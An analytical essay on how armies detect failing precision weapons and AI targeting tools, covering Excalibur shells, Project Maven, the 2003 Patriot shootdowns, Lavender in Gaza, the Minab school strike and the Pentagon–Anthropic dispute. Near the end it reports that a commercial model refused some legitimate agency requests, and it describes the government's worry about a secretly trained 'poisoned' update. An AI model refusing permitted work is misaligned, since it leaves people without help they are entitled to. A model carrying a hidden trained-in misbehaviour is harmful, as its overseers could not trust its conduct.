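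The cases that people can verify are also not typical. Suppose that staff manage to verify 60% of the correct nominations, because a tank full of ammunition burns for hours, but only 20% of the wrong ones, because a farm trailer leaves little to see. A system that is right 80% of the time will then appear to be right 92% of the time. Staff who compare this with the 90% from the test report will conclude that it is doing better than expected. They could still see the decline if they had measured the system in the same biased way before it happened, since it would have scored 96% then. A baseline from the field is therefore worth more than one from a test range. (All these numbers are invented.)

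Checking nominations also does not reveal the targets a system misses. If camouflage hides half of the enemy's tanks, every nomination may still be correct. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times (in a report carried by Air Force Times) that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Missed targets are mainly a military problem, but they can become a humanitarian one if a frustrated crew lowers the minimum confidence required for a nomination to find more tanks.

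The best time to verify is before the strike. Staff could pick some nominations at random, hold fire on them, and send a drone or ask nearby troops to check. Random selection matters because if officers check only the cases they find suspicious, the results will reflect their suspicions as much as the system's performance. However, some of the tanks will drive away while staff hold fire.

### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

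The Excalibur artillery shell is probably the best-documented case of a precision weapon's performance declining in a recent war. The American shell uses GPS satellites to steer towards coordinates that the gun crew enters before firing. It has no AI and does not recognise or choose anything, but the case shows how an army found out that a weapon had stopped working as its makers intended.

Ukraine's military analysed nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The confidential results reached the press in May 2024. The New York Times, as cited by Kyiv Post, reported that 55% of the shells hit their targets in January 2023 and 6% in August. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by Sun Journal, reported that the hit rate was more than 50% at first and less than 10% some months later. Both newspapers attributed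 the decline to Russian jamming.

The figures are uncertain. The Ukrainian analysts relied on people seeing the impacts, and warned that gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many went unobserved. The reported cost of each hit rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but a fall in the hit rate from 55% to 6% should have raised it about ninefold. According to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave Congress different numbers, a fall from 70% to 6% after six weeks.

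Jamming may not explain everything. The Kyiv Post points out that the crews may have had inaccurate coordinates or target heights, or skipped steps in the laborious programming. Some guided shells from other countries also became less effective, although they did not use GPS, and nobody seems to know why.

Gunners began to abandon Excalibur shells before analysts had finished their reports. A commander in the 45th Brigade said his unit had given up on the shells in early 2023, when the overall hit rate was supposedly still above 50%. If he is right, the hit rate on his part of the front had already collapsed, even though the average was still high. Other crews gradually went back to ordinary shells, partly because these were quicker to prepare. Ukraine's military wrote its reports between autumn 2023 and April 2024, and the United States stopped deliveries at about the end of 2023 because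 of the failures. The Japan Times (2024) reports that two artillery commanders confirmed the military had stopped using the shells.

Russia also jammed the JDAM, but Ukraine kept using it. The bomb's hit rate dropped within weeks of its arrival in February 2023. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, but the rate reached a new low in July after Russia added more jammers. Over most of the year, more than 60% of the bombs hit.

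A decline as steep as Excalibur's is easy to detect when somebody sees where the shells land. At a hit rate of 55%, five misses in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. But the shells flew 24 kilometres or more, so a crew needed a drone or an observer to know whether they had hit. The hit rates also don't show where the misses landed, which matters most for civilians. Commanders have a duty to choose means of attack that spare civilians, but once the shells had become this unreliable, being called precision weapons was no longer enough reason under that duty to prefer them to ordinary artillery.

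Patt also told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for about two weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure. If he is roughly right, a monitoring method that needs seven days takes up half of that time.

### The missing AI case

There seems to be no public record of an army tracking a decline in an AI targeting system's accuracy during a war. Project Maven comes closest. About a week after its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

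The 80% and 60% figures do not show a decline, because the software, the objects and probably the scoring had changed in between. The gap between 60% and 30% is more informative. An analyst who knows that it is foggy can treat the output with more caution, and a commander can forbid using the software in fog. But they get no such warning when the enemy changes the shape of its decoys.

Matviyuk's company and the other Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a human operator for now. This reduces the need to detect a decline in performance statistically, as long as the operator can recognise a wrong target and has enough time to do so.

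### Hidden changes as a test

Armies could find out how quickly their people notice a decline by causing one on purpose. During exercises, testers would secretly introduce new camouflage, false navigation signals, an out-of-date map or a slightly worse version of the software. They would then count how many nominations the crew accepted before anyone raised the alarm, and how often crews raised it when nothing had changed. Researchers have begun to build material for part of this. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), for example, provides simulated aerial images in different weather for testing whether software can detect its own errors.

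Exercises would not include an enemy who adapts, so armies would also need records from real operations. These would cover a random sample of target nominations, with the best available information on whether each was correct. Armies could publish how long it took to notice a decline in performance and still keep the accuracy figures secret.

Limits that lapse outside the tested conditions would be workable if crews usually noticed a ten-point fall in performance within a few dozen nominations. If it took them several hundred, commanders would need limits that hold even when nobody has noticed the fall, such as a short running time or a cap on the nominations a force may act on between checks.

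## Do people stop a system when they should?

Treaty limits, commanders' discretion and limits based on testing all depend to some degree on someone stopping the system after the crew notices a problem. An earlier calculation assumed that a supervisor would prevent four out of five wrongful strikes. Experience with real weapons suggests that this is optimistic, at least when people have only seconds to decide.

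### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says that an operator supervising a system must be aware of the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a communications link or a physical control. These conditions are based partly on experience with civilian machines.

To stop a strike when circumstances change, an operator needs to know about the change, have time to act and have a working link to the weapon. Any one of these can fail separately. She may see a tank clearly on a munition's video without knowing that a nearby town has begun to evacuate. She may learn of the evacuation only two seconds before impact, or learn of it in time but after jamming has cut the link.

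Stopping an attack takes awareness, time and a working channel, and all three can fail together, as they did on the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in December 2024. The crew mistook friendly fighters over the Red Sea for enemy missiles and fired two missiles at them. One hit, and the aircraft's crew ejected. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not restore it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Air Force Times version of the article reports that the carrier group's staff got their first sign of trouble in the minute the firing began, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile. Someone then radioed "Stop shooting at us", but calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened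 Fire*. People decided to fire in this case, but anyone trying to stop a machine would have needed the same three things.

An operator who is able to stop a system may still not do so. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, and of a "moral buffer", a distance from the act that makes people feel less responsible for it.

Suppose a system is about to carry out a wrongful strike. To take invented figures, the supervisor notices the danger in 90% of such cases, has enough time to act in 80% of those, has a working control in 90% of those, and decides to use it in 80% of those. The supervisor would then stop only about 52% of wrongful strikes, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Stopping four out of five would require a success rate of about 95% at every step.

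### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

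On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have.

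Other safeguards failed at the same time. Friendly aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which left them with a poor picture of the airspace around them.

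The Patriot crew could have prevented the attack by holding fire. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

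Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. After one crew shot down a Tornado jet, the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes of the accident.

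Commanders then tightened the limit. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The system could still track a target and prepare an attack, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to give commanders a second look before each shot. This is an insider's account, and the published British summary does not cover this period.

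The second shootdown happened under this restriction. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile near Karbala. According to the official findings described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre also labelled the track a missile, and then a second battery, closer to the front, detected it and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the other units more confident. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.

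The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare for a shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed White.

The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch, which would make the mistake a more ordinary one. But the official summary says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated proper procedures in doing so. The summary is quoted here from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news report. Its wording fits Hawley's version somewhat better, though it doesn't establish what the officer intended.

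If Hawley is right, the restriction added a human decision in the wrong place, because the officer's order both prepared the weapon and fired it. He also had no new information when he looked a second time, because the three stations that agreed were repeating the same error. An independent source, such as the returning jets' flight plan, would have helped more than another radar operator.

Patriot crews can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do this and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said the missiles reached his son in less than ten seconds. US Central Command later decided against disciplinary action.

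After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. There is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

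Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly flight. American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, or one shootdown for every 20,500. Friendly flights outnumbered missile attacks by more than 4,000 to one, so, as with the tanks and their civilian look-alikes earlier, even a low error rate per flight made a large share of engagements wrong. With only 11 engagements among about 60 batteries, most crews had no chance to learn from experience when to distrust an alarm.

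### When the system is right and people are wrong

A supervisor can also make things worse. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. The crew had a few minutes to check this data, but they were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an air attack. Under stress, crew members misread the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

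A civilian accident shows more directly how a needless intervention can kill people. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. To avoid a collision, their onboard computers told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see these instructions, told the crew that was supposed to climb to descend instead. They obeyed him rather than the computer, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

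Missile defence carries the same risk on a larger scale. When many missiles attack at once, operators who insist on approving every shot may not be able to keep up. Hawley, who is generally pessimistic about supervision, still thinks this situation clearly requires a high level of automation.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003, and none caused any damage. If the Air Force had required its approval from the first day, and that approval had come too late for three of the missiles, the rule might have saved two aircraft and three lives, but it would have let those three missiles through. Whether that would have been better depends on where they landed, and coalition planners were worried about chemical warheads.

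With the loitering munitions on the supply road, an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm. The enemy gets some trucks through, and the commander can try again tomorrow. A good rule for supervisors therefore depends on what happens if they stop the system by mistake. A crew hunting trucks should stop an engagement unless there is a reason to let it continue, while the opposite default might suit a crew defending a town from missiles.

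### What experiments add

In laboratory experiments, people have relied on automated systems both too much and too little. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the gauges of a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same problems 97% of the time.

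In a 2003 study, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted a computer aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it more and followed its advice more often, even when that trust was unwarranted.

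Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

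The experiment can't show that teaching officers about AI would have the same effect as the knowledge participants already had, because people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways. If the pattern does hold for soldiers, a short course might be harmful, because it could turn people who know nothing about AI into people who know a little.

Recent work on AI targeting advice is mostly legal and conceptual. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives the example of software that looks for threats in how people move and may flag a civilian who walks with an assistive device. If the officer also finds such movement suspicious, she thinks the mistake will probably go unnoticed. This is plausible, though Greipl does not test how often it happens. The problem differs from blind trust because the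 officer could check the output carefully and still agree with it.

None of these experiments closely matches a real military watch. The participants were mostly students or members of the public, nobody outranked them, and their lives were not in danger. The tasks also need fairly frequent errors so that researchers can measure how people respond, while a real air-defence crew might see one false alarm in a year. Real crews could do better than the participants because they have far more training, or worse because they are tired and afraid.

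Opinion surveys of officers are even weaker evidence, because an officer who says he would overrule the software may never have faced that decision. Surveys can show what officers think they are responsible for, but not how many would hold fire when their screen shows a missile approaching.

### Do training, design and more time help?

Defenders of supervision reply that poor preparation caused these failures, and there is good evidence that bad training contributed. The RAF board found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing blamed the decline of other skills on 12 years of focus on ballistic missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the *Gettysburg*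 had rejoined its carrier group only three days before the shootdown. It also reports that a senior officer cited too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody had contradicted the captain firmly enough.

There is much less evidence that better training solves the problem. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also tried out upgraded software and a new command post that would give a wider view to the people deciding whether to fire. Hawley reported in 2007 that crews in a 2006 test still made the kinds of error seen in Iraq far too often. But those crews had completed their courses without reaching the required standard, so the results are weak evidence of what well-trained crews could have done with the new equipment.

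Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had also not substantially lengthened training, the more expensive remedy. Crew members still moved on before they became proficient, he reported, and similar errors appeared whenever a test departed from the script. He recommends practice on hard and unfamiliar cases instead of rote drills, but he came to doubt that anyone can stay alert for hours in case of a brief emergency.

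Better design depends less on alertness. If "ready" and "fire" had been separate commands in every mode, the order on 2 April would have prepared the launchers without releasing a missile. After the accident, the British recommended a cockpit light that would show every failure of the identification device. Such a light would have warned the Tornado's crew. Both changes address a known fault, though, and the next accident may involve a different one. The Defense Science Board also wanted new displays and software to give operators more control over major decisions. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few options between letting the system fire and switching it off, so they could not easily question one doubtful track while still defending against real missiles.

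A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which makes it the best example in favor of slowing down. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have destroyed the battery during that delay. The argument for slowing down is usually stronger for decision-support systems, because an officer checking a list of trucks or buildings is often not under attack. Press reports from Gaza have described officers having only seconds for each target, which is enough time for little more than a glance at the screen.

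But a minimum review time does not ensure a careful review. The officer also needs something to check the recommendation against, and permission to reject it without having to justify every delay. Greipl expects time limits and similar safeguards to reduce the risk but not to be sufficient. No published trial seems to have compared how serving officers review the same AI targeting advice in one minute and in ten, though such a trial would be fairly cheap to run.

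### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from trained crews on long, ordinary shifts. Testers could add false targets to the exercises with hidden changes described earlier, then record how often the crew stops wrong attacks and right ones. They would also need to run the same scenarios with no supervisor to compare results, since a crew that prevents ten wrongful strikes but lets twenty missiles through may have made things worse.

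By the sample-size formula used earlier, such a trial needs about 15 inserted errors to distinguish a crew that stops 80% of them from one that stops 50%. The errors have to be rare, or the crew will start looking for them. With one error every three shifts, the trial would take about 45 shifts. If the result is closer to 50%, commanders should set the area, duration and permitted targets almost as if nobody were supervising the system.

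Real incidents could provide some of the evidence that exercises don't. In March 2026, three American F-15s were involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, according to the US Department of Defense, and their pilots survived. A useful public report on such a case would set out second by second what the screens showed, who knew that something was wrong, and when each of them could still have stopped it. Armies would need the same records for near misses, because inquiries that start only after a shootdown leave out the crews who held fire in time.

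## Who may change a limit during an operation?

An operator who holds fire makes a limit stricter for one engagement. Someone then has to decide whether the stricter limit applies to every crew, how long it lasts and who may lift it. IHL sets out when people must stop an attack, but it has no rule on who may reopen a closed area or switch a suspended tool back on.

### Five responses, from mild to severe

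Commanders who learn that an assumption has failed have roughly five options. These are based partly on law and partly on policy, and no treaty lists them together.

| Response | Change that calls for it | Who can order it | What to show before going back | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the limit | Civilians enter part of the area, or part of it is no longer within the tested conditions | The commander who set the limit, or anyone above | The civilians have left, or conditions are back to normal | Yes, where it is feasible and would spare civilians, but the figures are up to the commander |
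| Require human confirmation | Doubts about the tool's accuracy | The commander, or the officer in charge of targeting | A random sample of results is as accurate as the test report | It requires feasible verification; a fixed confirmation step is policy |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | The target proves to be protected, or the harm would be excessive | Anyone able to stop it | New information supports a fresh decision to attack | Yes, as far as feasible |
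| Suspend the tool | Repeated errors, a lost dependency or an untested update | The commander for one unit, higher headquarters for all | Engineers have found the cause and tested the repair | Not expressly, but it may follow from the duties to verify targets and choose suitable means |
| Withdraw the tool | A fault that nobody can repair | The defence ministry or the head of the service | A new version passes a new legal review | Yes, if no lawful use remains; otherwise it is policy |

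Commanders don't have to try these in order. When families appear on the supply road, the commander must first call off the attacks there and can then decide whether a narrower limit would allow flights over the empty southern end.

A faulty tool may call for several responses in turn. Suppose on Monday staff check twenty of the trucks their software lists, and six turn out to be farm vehicles when two would be normal. The commander orders pilots to confirm every truck by eye. On Tuesday, engineers trace the errors to a weekend update, so the commander suspends the software and higher headquarters suspends the updated version in every unit. On Wednesday, every unit goes back to the old version, which engineers have already tested, and nobody has to withdraw the software altogether.

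Restarting a tool takes more evidence than stopping it. In the sequential test described earlier, four errors in a row could be enough to raise the alarm. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, staff would need 29 correct results in a row, or 46 results with only one error. At ten verified results a day, that takes three to five days. During that time, the tool has to keep running so that staff have results to check, but nobody can act on its output.

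### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

The American principle that subordinate commanders may only tighten their rules of engagement could also apply to AI. Anyone involved in an operation could then tighten a limit, while only a higher authority could loosen it.

There is a simple argument for treating the two differently. Let p be the probability that civilians are on the road, h the harm if the munitions keep flying when civilians are there, and c the cost of grounding the munitions when the road is clear. Grounding them is the better choice if

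p × h > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + h)

If hitting civilians would do nine times as much harm (h) as grounding the munitions (c), the commander should ground them once the chance that civilians are present exceeds 10%, and keep them grounded until at least 90% sure the road is clear. If the trucks are carrying shells to guns that are bombarding a town, h and c may be about equal, and the threshold for grounding the munitions rises to 50%. The formula can only help the commander choose between lawful options, and doesn't override the duty to cancel an attack.

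This is a reason to require stronger evidence for loosening a limit wherever a mistake would do much more harm than a delay, but it doesn't establish who should judge the evidence. A higher headquarters is under less pressure to destroy a particular target, and it may know about an evacuation when the commander doesn't. But it usually knows less about the road, and it takes time to answer.

Soldiers can die while waiting for approval. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops at Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan. The troops called for artillery, but officers at a nearby base refused or delayed much of it. Five Americans died. Recent orders restricted fire near villages but allowed commanders to protect troops in danger, and a military investigation blamed ineffective leadership at the base. An approval process can therefore fail even when the rules permit the request.

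Slow approval can also lead to civilian deaths if the weapon is protecting civilians. Requiring approval for each Patriot shot in 2003 carried this risk. For the same reason, letting anyone tighten a limit is riskier for a gun that defends a town than for munitions that attack trucks. An enemy who learned of the rule could also send false reports of civilians to get the limits tightened.

A reasonable compromise is to treat restoring a limit differently from loosening it beyond the original approval. The commander on the supply road could reopen the road under the morning's limits once certain conditions were met, but night flights would still need permission from higher command. Headquarters could approve the conditions before the operation so that the commander doesn't have to wait for an answer. It could also make any extra permission expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it.

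The conditions for changing a limit can be met while civilians are still at risk. Suppose the order lets the commander reopen the road after a drone has seen no civilian vehicles for an hour. If families are still leaving in groups, at random times but on average every two hours, there is a 61% chance that no group will appear in a given hour. The drone would have to watch for six hours to reduce the chance of seeing no group to 5%, and by then it would be nearly dusk.

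### Gaza from October 2023

The best-known reports of an army loosening its limits concern Israel's war in Gaza. The New York Times reported in December 2024, from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that the Israeli leadership issued an order on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk five civilian lives and only rarely ten or more. Another order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership dropped that cap two days later.

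In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on how the Israeli army reviewed targets nominated by AI, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

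The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

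The change in the rules is therefore established. The exact figures and the 20-second reviews are allegations by people with inside knowledge that outsiders cannot check against the full orders. Some limits later became stricter. The New York Times reported that from November 2023 the army halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat, though the rules remained looser than before the war.

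A figure such as 20 may determine only which officer can approve a strike. It does not by itself make the strike lawful or unlawful, and the approving officer must still judge whether the harm is proportionate. But a high figure means fewer strikes reach a senior officer for a second opinion.

If the reports are right, a rule that only a higher authority may loosen limits would have changed little, because the leadership itself loosened them. There was also some evidence of accuracy, since a random sample of 400 names that is 90% correct gives a fairly precise estimate, between about 87% and 93%. The leadership reportedly accepted that about one name in ten was wrong. If no later check caught those errors, about one strike in ten would have had no lawful target, yet officers could still have accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in each of those strikes.

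### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Most of what is known about the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

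The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years and did not update that database either, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

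The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the commercial images from 2018 did show it, so perhaps the officials' images were older or less sharp than reported.

| Point | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have | Well established |
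| The site had visibly become a school | Commercial satellite images | Well established |
| The 2019 note never reached the targeting database | Officials' accounts of the inquiry | Reported |
| Some staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to catch outdated intelligence | Officials' accounts of the inquiry | Reported |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the target itself | None | No evidence for it |
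| The strike was a war crime | A UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe so | A finding, but not a court's and not binding |

The White House dismissed the mission's report, and a spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

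None of the officials described an order to relax the checks on targets. The checks seem to have weakened for lack of time and staff. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and with Maven's help, work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

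A rule about who may loosen a limit does not help if people can skip or shorten a check without asking anyone. An army could treat a skipped or much shortened check as a loosening that a named person must approve. The 2019 note suggests a similar gap in the rule that anyone may tighten a limit. The analyst noticed the change seven years before the strike but apparently had no way to take the site off the target list, or even to mark it there as doubtful.

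Suspending Maven alone would not have corrected the database. It would have been better to suspend every target whose supporting images were more than, say, a year old until someone had rechecked the target. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many they miss.

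### Limits set by a supplier

Software companies can also limit what armed forces do with their products, and the chain of command cannot lift such a limit without the company's consent. The main test of this is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the dispute began.

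American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

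On 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company's restrictions came from knowing how its models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His argument resembles the view that limits should follow from testing, except that the manufacturer both judges the evidence and sets the limit.

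The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a company should have no veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues more broadly that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of critical software creates uncertainty during operations.

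The Pentagon's argument is strongest against that telephone call, because a company executive would have to decide within minutes, probably without the classified facts, whether to loosen a limit during a battle. Commanders can plan around a ban much more easily when they know about it beforehand, because they can choose another tool. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond these usage terms.

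Other laboratories accepted different terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the contract allows all lawful purposes and bans using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. It also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters. Amodei reportedly called such a safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. In February, press reports said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

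### Could a supplier change a model in use?

In March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no technical means to do so, and the government did not rebut it. The company hands over a finished model, which does not change by itself. Once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or see the questions users ask. Any new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it first.

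A week later, Michael's second statement discussed only the risk from new versions. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, one that the company had secretly trained to misbehave. That is possible in principle, and testing might miss it for the same reasons it misses other rare failures. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. The best protections, such as keeping the old version and having a second supplier ready, would be the same for all of them.

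The contract limits could not have stopped an operation either, because Anthropic had no way to enforce them on the Pentagon's systems. But refusals that a company trains into a model take effect immediately, without anyone weighing the circumstances. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve this, but a military headquarters might not be able to wait for a fix.

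A supplier that hosts its software has more power over how it is used. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A model that runs in its maker's cloud could likewise be easier to change during an operation than Claude was, whatever the contract allows.

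The military, as the customer, can also cause the disruption. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it gave its units 180 days to do so. An army that needs six months to remove a tool can't rely on removal in an emergency, so it needs a faster way to suspend the tool and enough trained people to work without it.

### What the courts have decided

Two federal courts reached opposite results because they applied different statutes.

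| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Openly refusing contract terms is not sabotage | Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
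| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |

The California judge doubted that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, partly because Michael had written to Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court found the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the majority saw no conflict between the two rulings, because only the statute in the California case implies malice.

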